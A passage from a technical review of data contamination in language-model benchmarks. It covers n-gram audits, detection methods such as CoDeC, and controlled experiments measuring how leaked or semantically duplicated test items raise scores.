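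### OPT-IML's search procedure

For OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues compared every training task with every evaluation task. The procedure works like this:

1. Put the examples of both tasks through their templates, so that the search compares finished prompts.
2. Count the evaluation examples that share at least one 13-gram with the training task.
3. Divide by the number of evaluation examples.
4. If the result is above 1%, have a person read the pair and judge whether training on one task would give an unfair advantage on the other.
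5. If it would, remove either the training task or the evaluation task.
6. Keep both if they share only a broad source such as Wikipedia and their answers are unrelated.

For a training task $A$ and an evaluation task $E$, steps 2 and 3 compute

$$o(A, E) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \mathbb{1}\left[\,G_{13}(e) \cap G_{13}(A) \neq \emptyset\,\right]$$

where $G_{13}$ is the set of 13-grams in a text and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two sets have a member in common and 0 otherwise.

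RTE's validation split has 277 rows, one fewer than the SuperGLUE paper lists. Suppose it is the evaluation task, and there are three training tasks (invented for this example):

| Training task | RTE rows with a match | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing hypotheses for the same news passages | 40 | 14.4% | A person reads the pair and removes one task |
| Summarising Wikipedia articles | 12 | 4.3% | A person reads the pair and keeps both |
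| Mixed quiz questions, including two RTE rows copied with their labels | 2 | 0.7% | Nobody reads the pair |

The quiz dataset is the only one that leaks RTE labels and the only one that nobody reads. The 1% threshold usually catches a shared dataset or a shared source, but it lets a few copied questions through, and in a large test these can add up. QNLI has 5,463 questions in the version that Li and Flanigan used, so 54 of them could match without anyone reading the pair. The threshold helps with short questions. If only two of COPA's 100 validation questions were long enough to keep a 13-word run, the overlap would be 2%, and someone would read the pair.

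About 14,000 pairs were above 1%. Iyer and colleagues ended up with 1,545 training tasks and 122 evaluation tasks, or at least 188,490 pairs, so they had to read at most about 7% of them. Even at one minute per pair, that would take about 230 hours. Many of these pairs were probably false alarms. Every prompt from Super-NaturalInstructions includes a task definition, often several sentences long, so two tasks whose definitions share a sentence would match on every row, even if their questions were unrelated.

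### Matches in the passage and matches in the answer

After training the first FLAN, Google's developers searched the text its base model had trained on, more than 2 trillion tokens, for matches with 26 test sets. They called a test question "clean" if it shared no run of about 13 words with that text. They then compared FLAN's score on the clean questions with its score on all questions, using one template per dataset.

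| Test | Clean questions | Score on all questions | Score on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 183 of 277 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| COPA | 91 of 100 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| ANLI, first round | 14 of 1,000 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| SQuAD v2 | 106 of 11,873 | 41.3 | 38.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) | 61 of 9,536 | 22.4 | 33.0 |

A third of the RTE questions had a match, but the matches made no difference to the score. Across all 26 test sets, FLAN didn't tend to do worse on clean questions, meaning those without a match. The comparison is useless for ANLI, which has only 14 clean questions, so a single answer changes the score by 7 points. Clean questions may also be easier or harder than the rest for unrelated reasons.

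In the first round of ANLI, 97.3% of the matches were in the passage and not in the hypothesis, and in the second round 98.2% were. Most matches were also in the passage only for DROP (99.6%) and SQuAD v2 (97.2%). ANLI's passages in the first two rounds come from Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia has been trained on those passages, but not on whether a newly written hypothesis follows from them.

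The developers put an asterisk on FLAN's results for PIQA and ReCoRD, where accuracy was slightly lower on clean questions, meaning those without matches in the training data. Both tests ask for the best completion of a text, so a model trained on the complete text may have memorized the answer. In PIQA, 93 of 1,838 items had matches for both the question and its solution.

This check covered the base model's training text but not the instruction-tuning data. The argument that a matching passage is harmless is weaker for instruction tuning, because each passage comes with a target output. Anyone who finds a match there needs to know which part of the test question matched and what the training example asked the model to produce. A passage paired with a summary reveals little about an entailment label, but a passage paired with a hypothesis that follows from it reveals much more.

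### An audit of 309 training tasks

A more recent search covers many of the datasets behind T0 and FLAN-T5. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, developed a method for choosing the proportions of a training mixture. They fine-tuned models on mixtures drawn from 309 tasks and tested them on six benchmarks, so they needed to know whether the training data contained the test questions. Their tasks came from FLAN 2021, T0's data, a set of step-by-step reasoning datasets, Tülu 3, and GLUE and SuperGLUE. The audit compared 6,072,160 training and validation examples with the benchmarks in three stages:

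1. Exact matching of the full text, after converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and the wording that templates add.
2. A 13-gram search over tokens.
3. Semantic matching, to find paraphrases, translations and reformatted copies.

The exact matching found nothing in any benchmark. The 13-gram search found 424 candidates:

| Benchmark | Questions | 13-gram candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
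| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 30 | 0.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 1 | 0.1% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 541 | 5 | 0.9% |
| MATH, hardest level (competition problems) | 1,324 | 275 | 20.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 12,032 | 112 | 0.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 1 | 0.1% |

Chanda and colleagues don't count a candidate as a leak until someone has checked it, because two unrelated questions can share a formula or a standard instruction. That is reasonable, but they haven't settled the 275 MATH candidates, almost two thirds of the total. Even short formulas can contain many tokens, so many of these may be false matches. But the training tasks include NuminaMath-TIR, a collection of maths problems with solutions, so some real overlap is plausible. If a quarter of the candidates were real copies, about 5% of the MATH test would have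 leaked.

The paper gives no results for the semantic stage, the one that could find reworded questions. The lack of exact matches is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since changing a single word prevents a match.

The audit doesn't rule out overlap in the original collections either. Chanda and colleagues put FLAN 2021 alone at about 17.5 million examples, almost three times as many as they searched, so they presumably searched only the part they had available for training. They don't name Super-NaturalInstructions among the collections, so the audit doesn't settle whether tasks adapted from BIG-bench reached FLAN-T5 through it. They also rely on Google's statements that MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard were held out of the Flan data. They cite 44 MMLU-related tasks as removed, but the task counts in *The Flan Collection* differ by 57, so some of the missing tasks may be unrelated to MMLU.

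### Four ways to look for exposure in a model

Many developers publish neither their training data nor a list of datasets. Li and Flanigan tested four methods for detecting overlap in such cases, using 12 models and 16 classification datasets. Five of the models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, ranging from the original davinci to GPT-3.5-turbo, and the other seven had public weights. The study included OPT, the base model for OPT-IML, but not T0, FLAN-T5 or OPT-IML itself. Nine of the datasets, including RTE, COPA, SST-2 and BoolQ, were from before 2021, and seven were newer.

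Training data inspection means searching the data for examples of the task. Li and Flanigan could do this for Alpaca and Vicuna, whose fine-tuning sets are small and public. Both models are versions of Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca was fine-tuned on text generated by a GPT-3 model, and Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT. Li and Flanigan searched for a typical phrase for each task, such as "entailment" for RTE, and read the results. They report that both models outperformed LLaMA on every task for which the search found more than one example, based on the average of zero-shot and few-shot scores. Their full results give the two scores separately.

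| Model | Test | Examples found | Zero-shot accuracy, LLaMA → model | Few-shot accuracy, LLaMA → model | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | SST-2 | 8 | 57.8 → 87.3 | 93.6 → 93.2 | 50.9 |
| Alpaca | NewsMet (metaphors in headlines) | 4 | 31.0 → 46.9 | 52.3 → 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Alpaca | CREPE (false assumptions in questions) | 0 | 20.4 → 67.2 | 71.2 → 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Vicuna | RTE | 33 | 63.2 → 60.7 | 48.0 → 71.8 | 52.7 |
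| Vicuna | WNLI | 33 | 46.5 → 43.7 | 46.5 → 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Vicuna | QNLI | 28 | 51.5 → 59.0 | 57.7 → 70.3 | 50.5 |
| Vicuna | FOMC (central bank statements) | 1 | 39.1 → 28.4 | 50.2 → 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Vicuna | StrategyQA | 0 | 36.2 → 53.3 | 53.3 → 56.8 | 53.3 |

Alpaca's eight sentiment examples coincided with a large zero-shot gain and no few-shot gain, while Vicuna's gains on RTE and WNLI were entirely few-shot. The search found no examples for CREPE, where Alpaca had the largest average gain of either model. That gain still left Alpaca at or below the majority baseline, so it probably just learned to answer in the expected form. RTE and WNLI have the same search phrase and the same count of 33, so the examples are probably the same ones. If so, they are evidence that Vicuna was exposed to the task, but not that it trained on RTE. The results support the idea that a few examples can help,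 but eight rows with changes in both directions are not enough to estimate how much.

Inspection also misses tasks without a typical phrase. Li and Flanigan found no usable phrase for COPA, BoolQ or the two versions of NewsMTSC, a dataset about sentiment towards people and organisations in the news.

Task example extraction means asking the model to write training examples for a named task. Any example that demonstrates the task counts, even if it isn't in the real dataset. Among the nine older datasets, davinci-001 could write examples for three, davinci-002 for six and davinci-003 for all nine. This method found NewsMTSC in Vicuna, which inspection had missed, but it failed to find SST-2 and NewsMet in Alpaca, although inspection had found examples of both there. It doesn't work on base models, which can't follow the request. Li and Flanigan consider a positive result reliable, but a capable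 model might invent a plausible RTE example after training on research papers that describe RTE.

Membership inference, as Li and Flanigan use it, checks whether the model's output exactly matches the dataset's answer. They used Spider, in which the model turns an English question into a database query. They left the names of the database's tables and fields out of the prompt, so a model that got them exactly right had probably seen the query before. Newer models produced more exact matches, and the number of matches correlated strongly with accuracy when the prompt did include the names (0.88, reported as R in the text and R² in a figure caption). But more capable models probably remember more and also write better queries, and Li and Flanigan say they can't tell how much contamination adds to the scores. A few matches could also be lucky guesses, since a question about how many singers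 there are suggests a table called "singer". The method doesn't work for RTE, because every model that answers correctly gives the same "yes" or "no".

Chronological analysis compares tests released before the developers collected a model's training data with tests released afterwards. Of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, 136 involved an older test and 56 a newer one. Models beat the majority baseline significantly more often on the older tests, with and without demonstrations. Of the 51 newer combinations where extraction had also found nothing, only one was significantly above the baseline. The gap can be large between tests of the same skill. With demonstrations, davinci-003 scored 85.6% on RTE but 28.2% on NLI4Wills, a 2022 inference dataset about legal wills. The majority baseline on NLI4Wills is 55.7%.

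### Other explanations for the gap between old and new tests

Li and Flanigan say that chronological analysis catches most contamination but also raises false alarms, because scores can differ between old and new tests for other reasons. For example, newer tests may be harder. After removing tests known to be difficult for language models, such as GSM8K (school maths problems), they found no relationship between a test's release year and the accuracy of models fine-tuned on it (R² = 0.001). This is some evidence that the remaining newer tests are not harder, but a test with unusual labels can be easy after thousands of training examples and still hard with a few demonstrations.

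Answer format is probably another reason. On SST-2, davinci scored 0.3% without demonstrations and 91.7% with them. SST-2 has two labels and a baseline of 50.9%, so almost all of the answers davinci gave without demonstrations must have been in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Fairseq MoE, one of the open models, scored 0.0% on NewsMTSC without demonstrations. Some of the low scores on newer tests therefore come from unfamiliar answer formats, not inability to do the task. Rank classification would have avoided this problem.

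Li and Flanigan also argue that instruction tuning did not make the later GPT-3 models better in general, because performance rose on the older datasets and fell on the newer ones from davinci-001 to davinci-002. Their tables support this only for zero-shot prompts, where scores fell on five of the seven newer datasets. With demonstrations, scores rose on five of the seven. Three of those five date from 2021, so davinci-002, whose training data runs to June 2021, may have seen them. The few-shot results are therefore compatible with both general improvement and leakage.

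Contamination can also happen after the cutoff date. Researchers tested GPT-3 models on the FOMC dataset before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those inputs in later training. This can't happen to a model with fixed public weights, such as T0 or FLAN-T5.

### Testing the model with its own demonstrations

Newer detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to the test's text. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced one called CoDeC, which measures how a demonstration changes those probabilities. If a model has not trained on a dataset, an example from it usually makes the next example easier to predict, because the model picks up the style and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt what the model has memorised.

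For each text $x$ in the dataset, CoDeC measures the model's average log-probability per token on $x$ alone, and again with another example from the same dataset in front of it. The contamination score is the share of texts for which the extra example lowers the model's confidence:

$$\Delta(x) = \ell(x \mid \text{another example}) - \ell(x), \qquad S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta(x_i) < 0\right]$$

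The calculation skips the first ten tokens of $x$, where the switch from one text to the next affects the probabilities. A score above 80% on RTE's 277 validation rows means that confidence fell on at least 222 of them.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. Nearly all datasets that a model had trained on scored above 80%, and nearly all others scored below 60%. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and scores from 60% to 80% as ambiguous. In random pairs of one training dataset and one unseen dataset, CoDeC scored the training dataset higher 99.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% for a simple measure of how well the model predicts the text. Fine-tuning four models on chosen datasets raised the scores above 90%. Researchers have started using CoDeC to check their own benchmarks, for example in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

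A high CoDeC score doesn't show which kind of exposure occurred. After fine-tuning on MMLU, a model scored high even on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. For RTE, CoDeC therefore can't distinguish a model that trained on the validation rows from one that trained only on the training split. It is also sensitive to formatting, and adding labels such as "Question:" that weren't in the training text lowers the score. CoDeC fails completely on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scores above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat and reasoning left it poor at predicting ordinary text.

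An independent test was much less favourable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied CoDeC and two other detectors to 25 models, most of them instruction-tuned. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). The models included OLMo 2, an open model whose post-training data includes the training split of GSM8K but not the test split. CoDeC flagged the training split in only the smallest of three sizes, but flagged the test split in two. Another detector, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect data with data known to be unseen. It correctly flagged the GSM8K training split, but also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 hadn't trained on. A training split can differ from a test split in difficulty or style, and that difference can cause a false positive.

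The two CoDeC results are compatible because Zawalski and colleagues mostly compared text used to train base models with unrelated text, which is easier than comparing two halves of one benchmark. On average, CoDeC still ranked OLMo 2's data in a sensible order, with pretraining text highest, post-training datasets in the middle and unseen benchmarks lowest. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers, and they conclude that detectors can't replace disclosure of the training data.

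T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML would probably be harder still to test with CoDeC. OPT-IML was instruction-tuned only to predict answer tokens, so training on RTE may have had little effect on its ability to predict RTE's premises, which make up most of the text CoDeC uses. T0 and FLAN-T5 are built on T5, which reads the prompt with one component and writes the answer with another, so they don't assign probabilities to the prompt in the way CoDeC needs. The published training lists are much better evidence for these three families.

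### What a clean result supports

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a claim about a particular method and the data available to it. For example, if a 13-gram search of T0's 39 training datasets against RTE's validation split found nothing, those datasets would be very unlikely to contain whole RTE premises word for word. They could still contain rewritten questions, since n-gram filters catch few semantic duplicates, or translated ones, which *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) lists among the forms that surface matching doesn't easily catch. The search also wouldn't cover the much larger body of web text that T0's base model trained on.

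Finding no contamination through inspection or extraction means less when the tester can't see all the data. Li and Flanigan found that each method missed exposure that the other detected, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a model is uncontaminated. A low CoDeC score is also weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, especially a large one, because scores tend to fall as models get bigger.

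Release dates give the strongest evidence that a model's training data does not overlap with a benchmark. BigScience released T0 in October 2021, so its training data can't include GPQA, whose questions date from 2023, under any name or in any format. Chanda and colleagues use this argument for the older parts of their data. The argument depends on when the questions were written, not when the dataset was published, because a new dataset can reuse old passages or questions.

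*EvalSafetyGap* also lists what an audit should record: what it looked for, what access the auditor had, how the auditor calibrated the detector and checked for false positives, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. For the T0 example, a usable report would be: "We found no 13-word match between RTE's 277 validation rows and T0's 39 training datasets after removing template wording. We did not search for paraphrases or search the base model's training text."

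## How much exposure in training raises a score

To interpret a score, a tester needs to know how many points exposure to the test during training added, but even a thorough search only establishes that the exposure happened. Comparing existing models' scores on exposed and unexposed tests doesn't isolate this effect, because the tests usually differ in other ways too, as they do in Li and Flanigan's comparison of tests from before and after a training cutoff. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by training copies of one model with and without the exposure.

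Exposure in the experiments ranges from copied answers to practice with an answer format. None used T0, FLAN-T5 or OPT-IML, and none tested on RTE, so applying their results to those models is an extrapolation.

### Answers that a model can only memorise

Item overlap is measured most cleanly with questions that can't be answered without the answer key. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) generated 2,048 short programming tasks, each with one missing value and four options. The right option depends on a made-up registry, so a model that hasn't trained on the registry can only guess. For each combination of model (Mistral 7B or Gemma 4 31B) and language (SQL or Python), Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights on top of a fixed model. Each adapter trained on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has a score with exposure and one without, so differences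 in difficulty cancel out.

Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged (3.2 to 10.3 points), but changing the structure of the database or code while keeping the logic reduced it to between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

These gains are small for a model that trained on each answer 64 times. Their size probably depends on Singh's settings, such as the factor of 0.28 to 0.44 that scaled the adapters, so we can infer little from it about leaks in real training data. It is clear, though, that training on the answers raises scores and that rewording a test doesn't remove the advantage.

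Memorised answers also help less when they are long and the model samples at a high temperature, which makes its choice of each token more random. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), models wrote out solutions to maths problems from a test they had trained on. With 316 copies of the test in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% for solutions of 400 tokens. At low temperature, length made almost no difference. Neither length nor temperature reduces the benefit of memorising RTE answers, because each answer is a single word and rank classification involves no random choice.

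### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues studied training on semantic duplicates, which they call soft contamination. These duplicates can be hard to recognize. One question in MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Olmo 3's training data includes the problem of finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

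They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. The search had three steps:

1. Convert every training text and test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and rank the training texts by their closeness to each question.
2. For MBPP and CodeForces (competitive programming problems), take 100 of the closest 0.1% of matches per question from each of five training datasets, and have Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each one is a semantic duplicate.
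3. Have the stronger Gemini 3 Pro check the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash flagged.

Every MBPP question and 75.9% of CodeForces questions had at least one semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, partly because the judge missed some true duplicates in a sample they had labelled by hand. But the judge also flagged about 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs in that sample as duplicates. With hundreds of candidates per question, that error rate alone could produce a figure of 100%, unless the second check removed nearly all the false matches. Better evidence is that 90% of MBPP questions had a duplicate when the researchers looked only at the closest match, which a 5% error rate can't explain.

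No duplicates were found for MuSR, which asks a model to work out who committed a murder in a long story. For ZebraLogic, few semantic duplicates were found besides the word-for-word copies.

Published decontamination methods would have removed very few of the duplicate pairs:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's search for shared 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
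| GPT-3's 13-gram search | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All of these plus three standard baselines | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo team had already decontaminated its data before Spiesberger and colleagues searched it, so the remaining pairs were probably ones that decontamination filters tend to miss. The percentages might be higher on raw data. Filtering would still leave most semantic duplicates in place, since 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs share only an algorithm and have different problem statements.

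### Training on half of a test

To measure how exposure affects scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions in both halves. The unseen half matters more here because it corresponds to RTE's validation split for a model that trained on RTE's training split.

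They also tested each model on a control, a different benchmark from a similar domain. They call it shallow generalisation when accuracy rises on the unseen half but not on the control, since the model has then improved at the benchmark without clearly improving at the skill it tests. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval, another set of Python problems, for MBPP.

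| Test | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories with the same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | New stories with all clues about the innocent suspect changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Closest non-duplicates in the supervised fine-tuning data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
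| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased, with clues shuffled and categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Closest non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Alternative Python solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
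| MBPP | Closest non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

MuSR gives the clearest result. Both halves improved by about 20 points, and it hardly mattered whether the training stories were copies or new. The model had therefore learned how stories from this benchmark work rather than memorising particular ones, and 125 stories were enough. Some of the improvement also came from the quality of the solutions, because accuracy reached only about 82% with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher.

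The flat score on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, is weak evidence that the skill didn't transfer. Olmo 3 scores 28% on it, where guessing gives about 24%, and a test this hard for the model may not show a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge is a poor control for ZebraLogic because it consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles.

Only exact copies raised accuracy on ZebraLogic, by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. Paraphrases had almost no effect, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rewritten puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the original test. Olmo 3 had also already trained on many of the questions in the "unseen" half.

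The MBPP results don't fit the idea of shallow generalisation. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. Alternative solutions raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points, but they also raised accuracy on the HumanEval control by 11.7 points, so training on several solutions to each problem probably just improves Python ability in general. The 7.2-point gain could also be chance, since each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

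Fine-tuning on the closest non-duplicates didn't raise scores on any test, and Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a similar topic alone isn't enough to do so. The evidence for this is weaker for MuSR, because even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, compared with over 0.8 for the highest matches for the programming tests.

### A smaller dose in a larger mixture

Training only on duplicates of one benchmark is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. Among the 0.1% of training texts closest to an MBPP question, about 40% were semantic duplicates of it, which means about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question.

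They then applied this rate to MuSR. They took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories. A second version had exact copies instead, and a third had neither. They fine-tuned three base models on each version for ten epochs (passes through the data).

| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
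|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and all three differences were statistically significant. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain (p = 0.037). After five epochs, its contaminated and clean versions scored the same on the unseen half. The later gap arose partly because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which is roughly chance because each story has two suspects.

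Exact copies had a less consistent effect. They raised accuracy on the unseen half by 6.6 points for Qwen3 and 11.7 for Qwen3.5, but not at all for Olmo 3. Both Qwen models learned the seen stories almost perfectly, so near-perfect recall of some items is a poor guide to how much accuracy on the others has risen.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their duplication rate as realistic, which is only partly true. The rate comes from MBPP, whose simple problems are the easiest to duplicate by accident, while MuSR had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. Because they duplicated all 125 stories at once, MuSR material made up 5% of the mixture. The experiment is therefore good evidence about mixtures that draw 5% of their examples from one benchmark, but weaker evidence about accidental leaks. A developer who deliberately adds a dataset's training split can easily reach that share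 in a small mixture, though not in one the size of Flan 2022.

### How later training affects an old leak

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, which could make it either less or more likely to reproduce leaked material. Which effect this training has matters more now, because the current base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their input.

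Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, leaked test questions into four small base models on purpose: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They continued each model's pretraining on 25 billion tokens of web text, maths and code. In one version, they scattered five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP through the first 2 billion tokens. The other version had no test questions. They then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' own training splits, which contained no test questions, using one of two methods:

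- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the given solution to each question. T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML all used this method.
- Reinforcement learning, here an algorithm called GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each question and rewards those that are correct and in the right format.

The leak raised scores sharply at first, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the 25 billion tokens. Post-training restored it, and the contaminated version then led the clean one by more than 2 points for every model on both tests, except the smallest model on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning. The largest lead was 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning produced a larger lead than reinforcement learning for all models except the smallest.

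To find out whether the contaminated models had become better at maths in general, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested them on GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K questions. They compared the two leads:

$$d = \left(M^{\text{contam}}_{\text{GSM8K}} - M^{\text{clean}}_{\text{GSM8K}}\right) - \left(M^{\text{contam}}_{\text{GSMPlus}} - M^{\text{clean}}_{\text{GSMPlus}}\right)$$

Here $M$ is a model's accuracy on the test named below it. If the contaminated version leads by 3 points on GSM8K and 1 point on GSMPlus, then $d$ is 2, and the leak has helped mostly on the leaked test. After supervised fine-tuning, $d$ grew with model size, and the lead on GSMPlus stayed about the same. After reinforcement learning, the lead grew on both tests, and $d$ shrank with model size and became negative. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turns part of a leak into a more general skill.

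That conclusion depends on GSMPlus being a clean test, which is doubtful. Its questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, so a model trained on GSM8K has an advantage on GSMPlus too. HumanEval is a better control for MBPP because it isn't built from the same problems, and the pattern there was similar.

The leads are also small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. When both versions score about 50%, the method Kocyigit and Yildirim use for their 95% confidence intervals gives a margin of about 3.8 points either way on the difference, which is larger than most of the leads. That method treats the two scores as independent, although both versions answered the same questions, so it probably overstates the uncertainty from the test set. But they didn't repeat training with different random seeds, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Nearly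 all the leads are in the same direction, which is better evidence than any single lead. Kocyigit and Yildirim also caution that they tested only five copies, a late leak and models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### Practice with the task, without the test

Training on a kind of task can raise a model's benchmark score even if the model never sees the benchmark's data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Examples include adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing the pretraining mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but wanted to know how much it distorts comparisons between models.

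They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K with five demonstrations per question. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind, so they divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Then they fitted this regression to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy.
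- $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, which they estimate as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens.
- $c_e$ is the point on the log scale of computation below which models do no better than guessing.
- $\alpha$ is the gain in accuracy for each unit of $\log C$ above that point.
- $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same computation.
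- $r$ is the accuracy from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU's four-option questions.

For example, Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its $C$ is about 8.4 × 10²³. Llama 3 8B is much smaller but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its $C$ is similar, about 7.2 × 10²³. The regression would predict nearly the same score for both, apart from $\theta$, which applies only to the newer Llama 3.

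For the same amount of computation, newer models scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU (estimated $\theta$ = 0.073) and about 19 points higher on GSM8K (0.191). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, using about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on both tests and no longer significant. Older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, as they would if the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

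#### Recreating the gap

This pattern alone doesn't prove that task training caused the gap, so the experimenters tried to reproduce it. Using only the older models, they fine-tuned one copy of each for one epoch on the task data and kept another copy as a control. The fine-tuned group led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the real gaps between old and new models. They then fine-tuned both groups on the task data, and the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. Fine-tuning both groups can therefore remove nearly all of an advantage known to come from task training.

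Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Both tests normally use cloze evaluation, which is rank classification without listing the options in the prompt, and newer models had no significant advantage on either test in that format. When the prompt listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning all models on the multiple-choice data reduced the gaps to 1.4 points or less.

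In the reverse experiment, cloze prompts cut the newer models' lead on MMLU from 6.8 points to an insignificant 0.8. Leaked questions can't easily explain these results, because the questions were the same in both formats and a model that had memorised them should have had an advantage in either. The newer models had mostly improved at answering multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more.

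#### Where the effect is weaker

The adjustment worked less well on some other tests:

| Models | Test | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 base models | GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 56 base models | MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 56 base models | BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 56 base models | MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 56 base models | MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
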